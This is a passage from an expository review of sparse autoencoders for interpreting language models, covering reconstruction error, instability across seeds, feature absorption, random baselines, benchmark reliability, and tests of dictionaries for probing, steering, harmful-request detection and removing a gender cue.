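A dictionary can fail as a description of a network in three ways. It may leave out part of each activation. It may be only one of many dictionaries that fit the activations equally well. Its latents may reflect patterns in the text or quirks of the autoencoder rather than anything the network learned in training. Researchers have found evidence of all three failures, some of which have known remedies.

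### How much the dictionary leaves out

Researchers usually measure reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that always returns the average activation. Even a small error can affect the model's predictions, so they also measure how much the loss rises when reconstructed activations replace the originals at one layer.

That rise means little without something to compare it with. Bricken and colleagues compared it with the rise from setting the activations to zero, which is how they arrived at 79 and 94.5 percent for their one-layer transformer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the GPT-4 dictionary, explains why this comparison flatters dictionaries for the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream destroys almost everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction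 looks good beside it. Suppose the loss is 2.00 normally, 2.18 with rebuilt activations and 12.00 with zeros (invented numbers). The dictionary then recovers

(12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 98.2 percent

The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent on this measure. The OpenAI researchers preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss that GPT-4 has when it runs on rebuilt activations. They found that it would take 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures describe the same result. They differ so much because a model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of most of the training.

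That was in 2024, and the dictionary covered a single layer. Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the error may never reach zero. When the OpenAI researchers fitted a curve to the errors of dictionaries of different sizes, the fit improved substantially if they included a constant error that would remain at any size. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure other than sparse features. They also pointed out that perfect reconstruction would not prove success, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could achieve it without explaining anything, by giving every possible activation its own latent.

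### Structure in the error

The part of an activation that a dictionary misses is not only noise, so researchers can't assume it is safe to ignore. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear formula that predicts a dictionary's error from the original activation, using open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The formula accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. A similar formula for the size of the error accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variance.

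A dictionary that shrinks every activation would also leave a predictable error. If it always returned 90 percent of the activation, the error would be the other 10 percent. Engels and colleagues found that this shrinkage didn't account for most of the effect. They concluded that there are large sets of directions that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn.

Bigger dictionaries learn some of what smaller ones miss, but they do poorly on mostly the same tokens. As dictionaries grew with a similar number of active latents, the part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the latents less interpretable than for the predictable part. The unpredictable part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. These results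 suggest that some of what dictionaries miss isn't made of sparse features that a bigger dictionary would eventually find.

Another worry about the error, that dictionaries lose something especially important, has mostly gone away. Gurnee's results had suggested this because a dictionary's errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another instead of in a random direction.

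### One direction can hide the rest

The standard measure of error can also be badly misleading. In many language models, a few numbers in the residual stream become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations help control where the model attends. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models and found that these activations caused 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction.

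If w is that direction's share of the variance, the reported error is a weighted average:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained everywhere else)

Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance by the usual measure. The dictionaries reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly but missed 33 percent of the variance in the other directions. Those other directions made up only about 0.11 percent of the total variance, so the reported error was only about 0.04 percent (0.0011 × 0.33).

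These dictionaries were small, with four latents for every number in the activation, and were trained on only 5 million tokens. The distortion is much weaker in published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported error, compared with almost 900 times for the Qwen dictionaries.

Delisle and Tan also propose subtracting the main direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9 percent in Qwen, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. The method gives researchers an accurate measurement, but it recovers little of the missing content in most models.

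### Different runs find different latents

Autoencoders trained from different random starting values, or seeds, learn different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their latents. In their own experiments, Delisle and Tan counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity to a latent in the other dictionary was at least 0.7. By this measure, between 44 and 68 percent of latents were shared across whole dictionaries.

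In seven of Delisle and Tan's ten models, the 50 latents that mattered most to the model recurred across runs less often than the rest. In five of those models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 had a match in another run. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by how much the loss rose when they set it to zero.

The main direction causes different runs to learn different sets of latents. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct the activation at a strength of 10. Two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reconstruct it, at a strength of 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. TopK training does not favor either solution as long as both stay within the permitted number of latents. Infinitely many other pairs would also work, so each run ends with a different set.

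If a researcher removes one latent of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75). The second coordinate is a sideways part that was not in the original activation. In the four models Delisle and Tan tested, upsetting the sideways balance accounted for 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing an important latent. Those latents therefore ranked as important largely because of how the dictionary happened to split one direction.

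An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its strength of 10 is less than the pair's total of 12.5. Adding this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of important latents with a match in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Removing the main direction before training raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Neither improvement extends to the whole dictionary. With the main direction removed, about a third to a half of all latents still had no match.

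Delisle and Tan also cite a more encouraging result from Gerasimov and colleagues (2026). Individual latents often fail to recur across training runs, but the subspaces they span together largely do, and the stable latents carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Different runs therefore find largely the same important part of activation space but often divide it into different latents, which are the units that researchers label. To make it easier to compare runs, Google DeepMind released some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries in versions trained from different seeds.

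### Larger dictionaries add latents and divide old ones

The number of latents also affects what a dictionary contains. According to Engels and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues found that the extra latents in a larger dictionary include features the smaller one lacked and narrower versions of features it already had. The new features show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The narrower versions result from feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had also seen, and may or may not reflect distinctions the model makes.

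Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, saw autoencoders split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, and reproduced the effect in toy models. The base64 latents, by contrast, were split by a distinction that mattered to the model's predictions, so researchers have to test each split separately.

### How one latent absorbs another

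Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over a general property, produces latents whose labels look right but have unexpected exceptions. Suppose a model represents the property "begins with S" by the direction (1, 0) and the particular word "short" by (0, 1). The word "snake" then gives the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

| Word | Activation | Separate latents: "S", "short" | After absorption: "S", "short" |
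|---|---|---|---|
| snake | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After absorption, the latent for "short" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), which includes the first letter, and the "S" latent does not activate on that word. An encoder can easily produce this pattern by computing the "S" latent as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the activation.

Anyone who reads the passages where the "S" latent is active will find only words that begin with S and conclude that the label is correct. The mistake appears only in passages where the latent is inactive. If "short" makes up 8 percent of words beginning with S, the latent misses 8 percent of them. Subtracting the latent to remove the model's knowledge of first letters would also leave "short" unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn researchers not to take an inactive latent as a sign that the information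 is absent.

Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists a mean absorption score of 0.08 on a first-letter test, where 0 would mean no absorption, though the amount varies by letter. Matryoshka training is supposed to reduce the problem, and Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that this training helps autoencoders detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. But the incentive behind absorption is hard to remove, because whenever one property implies another, a method that rewards using few latents can use one fewer by merging the two.

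### The encoder limits what a dictionary can find

The examples so far have assumed that every feature is a single direction. If some features have other shapes, an autoencoder's type determines which of them it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the region of activation space in which a latent becomes active.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents small, medium and large objects as the points 1, 2 and 3 along one line. A latent can respond to large objects alone, with a boundary at 2.5, or to small objects alone, with one at 1.5. No latent can respond to medium objects alone, because any boundary that includes them also includes the small or the large ones.

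TopK latents compete with each other, so which ones are active depends mainly on the angle of the activation. This lets TopK isolate some concepts that a flat boundary can't. However, small, medium and large objects in the example all lie in the same direction, so the same latents would be active for each size, and only their strengths would differ. TopK also activates a fixed number of latents, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. But the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

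Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on real activations, and found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. They then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. Switching designs can therefore reveal some concepts and obscure others. A researcher who doesn't know the shapes of a model's features in advance can't tell which design is right.

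### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary could pass every test of reconstruction and stability and still describe nothing the network learned in training. To check for this, researchers also train dictionaries on transformers with random weights. Bricken and colleagues did so with a copy of their transformer whose weights had been shuffled. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues found similar overall labelling scores for random and trained transformers in several of the settings they tested.

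A network with random weights still gives each token its own list of numbers, so passages that share words produce similar activations. A latent that responds to one word is easy to label, and a language model given the label can predict the latent's activity accurately. The score measures how well a label predicts a latent, so an accurate label for a pattern in the text scores as well as one for something the network learned.

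The similarity that Bricken and colleagues found between the dictionaries of two transformers also doesn't prove that the dictionaries describe what the networks compute. Both models were trained on the same text, so latents that only reflected the text would have matched too. Interventions are better evidence. Removing the Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which couldn't happen in a network that had never learned to predict them.

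### A test with known features

Researchers can't check a dictionary against a language model's true features, but they can create artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so that both settings matched the artificial data.

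When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, the features ranged in frequency from about 1 activation in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

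The uneven frequencies partly explain this. Under the formula Korznikov and colleagues used to generate the frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features produce about 59 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent produce nearly 99 percent. A dictionary can therefore learn a small share of the features and still reconstruct much of the data. The low recovery rates are a very serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features in order to find rare and dangerous ones, as Elhage and colleagues hoped to do, but less so for anyone describing a model's typical behaviour.

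When features were equally common, three types of autoencoder found directions that rebuilt the activations fairly well but were not the directions that had generated them, so differences in frequency can't explain those results. TopK's success may depend on having the right number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. In the experiment with 128 known features that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovered far fewer of them when researchers set that number too high.

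The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike the features of language. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the features harder to recover.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether dictionaries would score worse if they couldn't learn properly. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 74,000 latents, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

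- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each latent is active.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent is active are random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

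They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on standard tests. The probing test checks how accurately a single latent can classify text, for example by language or profession. The editing test replaces some of the latents for one city with those for another. A successful edit moves Paris to Japan without also changing the language that people in Paris speak. These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents:

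| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated labelling test where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Some latents of the restricted autoencoders even seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

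Korznikov and colleagues say that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they use the best baseline for each test. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every test. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

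The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It can therefore be 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, which lets it reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature. This change lowered the editing score to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64, so most of the performance remained even when the directions could hardly move.

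The probing result is the most troubling because the frozen decoder, whose directions are random, came within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder. The researchers attribute this to the large number of latents. Among tens of thousands, some will match a concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. A new design that clearly beat the baselines would be better evidence of real features.

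### Whether the benchmarks can tell dictionaries apart

If random dictionaries score well, the tests may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin measured how much each score varied across repeated tests of the same autoencoder, whether scores improved during training, and whether they matched the ground truth on artificial data.

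Two tests performed so badly that he recommends abandoning them. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents linked to one category and checks whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for other categories. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and checks whether the classifier relies on the cue less. When these tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal gave higher scores to worse autoencoders when it removed many latents.

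Researchers often use benchmarks to choose between similar designs, but the remaining tests did this poorly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For several other measures, the best variant depended on the seed. Apart from the reconstruction measures, the most reliable was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

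Chanin's noise estimates also help to interpret the random baselines. For the five-dataset probing test with one latent, he estimates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but they didn't find that gap significant either. The editing test is much less noisy, with a threshold of 0.004, so the low editing scores of the frozen encoder and frozen decoder are probably real. This suggests that random parts do make dictionaries worse, but that the probing test, one of the field's standard tests, is too noisy to detect it.

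Reconstruction error distinguishes autoencoders most clearly, but the experiment with 3,200 known features showed that it can be low even when the learned features are wrong. No current benchmark can both reliably tell similar dictionaries apart and confirm that their latents are features of a language model.

### Testing latents by their effects

A stricter test takes a task that researchers already understand and checks whether the dictionary's latents affect it as their labels predict. Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model's attention heads use three facts: which name appears twice, which appears once, and the order of the names.

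For each value of these facts, the researchers used the known answers to build a direction. The direction for "Mary", for example, is the average activation over sentences where the answer is "Mary", minus the average over all sentences. They used these directions as a benchmark for dictionaries learned without labels.

One test asks whether the rebuilt activations are sufficient for the task, by substituting them for the originals. Another asks whether they are necessary, by adding only what the dictionary failed to rebuild to the average activation:

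x′ = x̄ + (x − x̂)

If the error contains nothing useful, the model should do as badly with x′ as with the average activation x̄. If the model still does well with x′, the dictionary leaves out something the task depends on. The researchers also edited latents to swap one name for another and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for the task, and some of the newer types of autoencoder could edit the names about as well as the labelled directions could. This is good evidence that a dictionary can find variables the model uses. But the editing result came from autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, and researchers can make the comparison only on a task whose relevant facts they already know.

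Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about how a network normally works. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b. The value of a shows whether a concept is present, but nothing later in the network uses it. The output depends on b, which is normally zero. A researcher finds the direction (0.71, 0.71), which correlates with the concept because it includes a, and uses it to transfer the concept from one input to another. This changes the activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is now 0.5, although the model never used the concept this way before the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. An intervention shows what the model does with an altered activation, and researchers need further tests to show that the model normally computes its output the same way.

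### Which faults a better dictionary could remove

Several of these problems come from particular autoencoders. Researchers can stop massive activations from distorting the measurements, and an L1 penalty or a different input largely stops the most important latents from changing between runs. Matryoshka training aims to reduce absorption. Designs like SpaDE can accommodate features that existing encoders miss, but researchers have to guess the features' shapes first. Better benchmarks would make it easier to tell which of these changes are improvements.

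Many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, and a model trained only for prediction comes with no list of features to show which set is correct. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier mathematical work on dictionary learning had already shown that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee finding the true directions unless the data meet strong conditions. Other methods that start from a finished network have the same problem. A matrix can be split into components in many ways, and a natural language autoencoder could describe activations in a private code. Each method needs a further rule for choosing an answer, such as using as few parts as possible, and the network may not be organized according to that rule.

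Built-in interpretability avoids some of this by fixing the units before training. But researchers would still have to test units like Steerling's, because most have no names and concept leakage can affect the rest.

An approximate dictionary can still support some conclusions. If a researcher claims that one latent made a model more likely to answer "Austin", they can change that latent, leave the reconstruction error in place and see whether the probability of "Austin" changes as predicted. This test works even if the rest of the dictionary is incomplete. Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. A researcher who finds no active latent for deception can't conclude that the model isn't representing deception, because the feature may be too rare for the dictionary to have learned, part of the reconstruction error, or absorbed into a more specific latent.

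## What dictionaries are useful for

An imperfect dictionary is still useful if it helps researchers do something better than they could without it. Several groups have tested dictionaries on practical tasks against methods that need less compute. Those methods usually did better when researchers already knew which property they were looking for. Dictionaries have done better at finding properties that nobody had specified, although fewer of those results include a comparison with other methods.

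### Linear probes

To train a linear probe to recognise a property, researchers collect some examples that have it and some that don't, record the activation x for each, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

is close to 1 for the examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. A still simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other and uses the result as the direction.

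Researchers often score such classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

Probes are the natural alternative to dictionaries because a latent is computed from activations in nearly the same way as a probe's output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe's direction can be optimized for its task, whereas a dictionary's directions are trained to reconstruct activations. The dictionary also loses part of each activation, so it can't supply information that a probe lacks.

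The argument for dictionaries is that they should help classifiers work on unfamiliar data. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier that can use only a few latents should be less prone to this, provided those latents stand for the concepts that matter.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this argument. They reasoned that if dictionaries will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, dictionaries should already help with some task people care about. The team trained classifiers to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful.

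The team took harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets and trained on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, a passage meant to trick the model into complying. Other prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and included kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that weren't in the training data.

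A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B separated the training prompts perfectly and had an AUC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents fitted them and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

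The team also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstructions. Their AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar prompts. For unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope dictionary and 0.039 lower with the version trained further on conversations.

The dictionary also helped the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the best latents for telling the two datasets apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. This led the team to remove such differences before training the final classifiers. The linear probes benefited from this fix too, and might have done worse on unfamiliar prompts without it.

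Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the latents fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have missed the right concepts or learned them badly. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject). It still expected dictionaries to help with puzzling model behaviour but no longer thought they would transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

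### Whether this was a test of dictionaries

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that the experiment tested a different claim, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, he argued, that counts against interpretability in general as much as against sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect dictionary, with a readable latent for everything in the activations, might not give sparse probes an advantage on unfamiliar data. He would accept a test in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use.

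Another participant suggested that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, which usually but not always matches the benchmark's labels. A probe trained on the labels learns the benchmark's concept, while a good dictionary should find the model's. A fairer test would be how well each predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

These objections could explain why the sparse probes failed, but they don't fully explain the results for reconstructed activations. Probes on those activations could use every direction in the reconstruction and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the dictionary had lost or distorted information that an ordinary probe could use.

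One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implied a failure to find the right concepts. The researcher added that other failed applications and faults such as absorption were also reasons for the change of priorities.

### Probing across 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of properties than harmful intent. They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared probes on latents with five kinds of baseline, mainly on Gemma 2 9B.

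Someone who tries many dictionaries and reports the best one will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured it on separate test data. They did this with and without latent probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when it was an option, and average performance was slightly lower than without latent probes.

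Latent probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The researchers tested these conditions because dictionaries seemed more likely to help when the data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and randomly changed up to half of the labels. On eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training examples, latent probes often did worse than a linear probe.

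For example, a latent that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Someone who had read only English examples wouldn't know that the latent was inactive on the French phrase for "living room".

Other Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for dictionaries in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this approach on 60 of their tasks, latent probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent when they used only the last token. They then added a baseline that also used the whole prompt, learning how much weight to give each token. The latent probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent, which suggests that much of their apparent advantage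 came from using more of the text.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering by latents with other ways of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B write about a chosen concept. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents, so each concept should have had its own latent.

A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

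score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model that ignores the question to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0.

The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a passage. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
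| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Many of the dictionary's failures in detection seem to come from poor labels, because using labelled examples to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. That score only matched that of a classifier that counts words, and choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the latents at steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept isn't necessarily good for steering towards it.

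Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underestimated dictionaries. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded latents with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one.

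At several of the sites the researchers used, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting was still better. Dropping the check on the latents' effects made only a modest difference, so a latent whose activity matches a subject usually also makes the model write about it. Some latents therefore steer well, and published labels can hide this. But the researchers kept only the best matches, so a dictionary may not have a good latent for every concept a user wants.

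Prompting is also hard to beat, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product. Even Steerling-8B, which has built-in concept directions, needed extra training before steering worked about as well as prompting had.

### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

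People who train dictionaries often hope that more readable latents will also be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 sparse autoencoders of five types, trained on three models at six levels of sparsity. They gave each autoencoder an automated interpretability score and a steering score from the AxBench procedure.

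To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of autoencoders and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The association was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with several hundred active latents.

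The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 52 percent over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the association between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero.

These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they are compatible with the finding that steering with an accurately labelled latent tends to have the expected effect. But making a dictionary easier to read doesn't necessarily make it better for controlling the network.

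### Removing a misleading cue

A method that people can interpret has an advantage on some tasks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels couldn't show whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

The researchers found 67 latents of Pythia-70M that the classifier relied on. They read the passages that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They call this method SHIFT. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. The table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers match gender, and 50 percent means no relation.

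| Classifier | Profession (percent correct) | Gender (percent matched) | Profession, worst group (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

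After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although none of its training examples separated gender from profession. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the classifier remained much worse.

However, they hadn't tried a simpler baseline. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports an experiment on another model in which the researchers deleted gender-related words from the one-sided biographies and trained a classifier on what was left. It was 92.7 percent accurate on balanced data, compared with 89 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data. This was a single run, so deleting the words probably isn't better than training on balanced data, but it does show that the task doesn't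 require a dictionary. The paper concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT.

Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks SHIFT addresses a problem that few other methods can, because for some unwanted cues there is no list of words to delete and there are no labelled examples that isolate the cue. For example, it might be hard to collect data that separates a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. Nobody has yet shown that SHIFT works in such a case.

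*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster way to find the latents. On the same biographies, the method was about as accurate as SHIFT in three language models, and it used fewer latents and less computation. However, the task can still be solved without latents.

### Properties that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to reconcile the mixed results. Dictionaries did badly on tasks where someone supplies a concept and uses the method to detect, add or remove it, but did well when the task was to find which concept matters. That concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it mattered.

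Their best evidence comes from an earlier study led by Movva, which asked, for example, what makes people click on news headlines. The method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings.
2. Select the latents whose activity best predicts the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

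This study did compare the dictionary with simpler methods, including asking a language model for hypotheses, grouping the headlines by topic, and counting short phrases. The dictionary produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, but it is the clearest case of a dictionary outperforming the alternatives.

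The dictionary's faults do less harm when generating hypotheses than in detection. Suppose a latent for protests fails to respond to a third of the headlines about them. A detector built on that latent would miss those headlines. A researcher who only wants a hypothesis can take it from the latent's description and test it without the latent, by having a language model mark every headline that mentions a protest and checking whether the marked headlines get more clicks.

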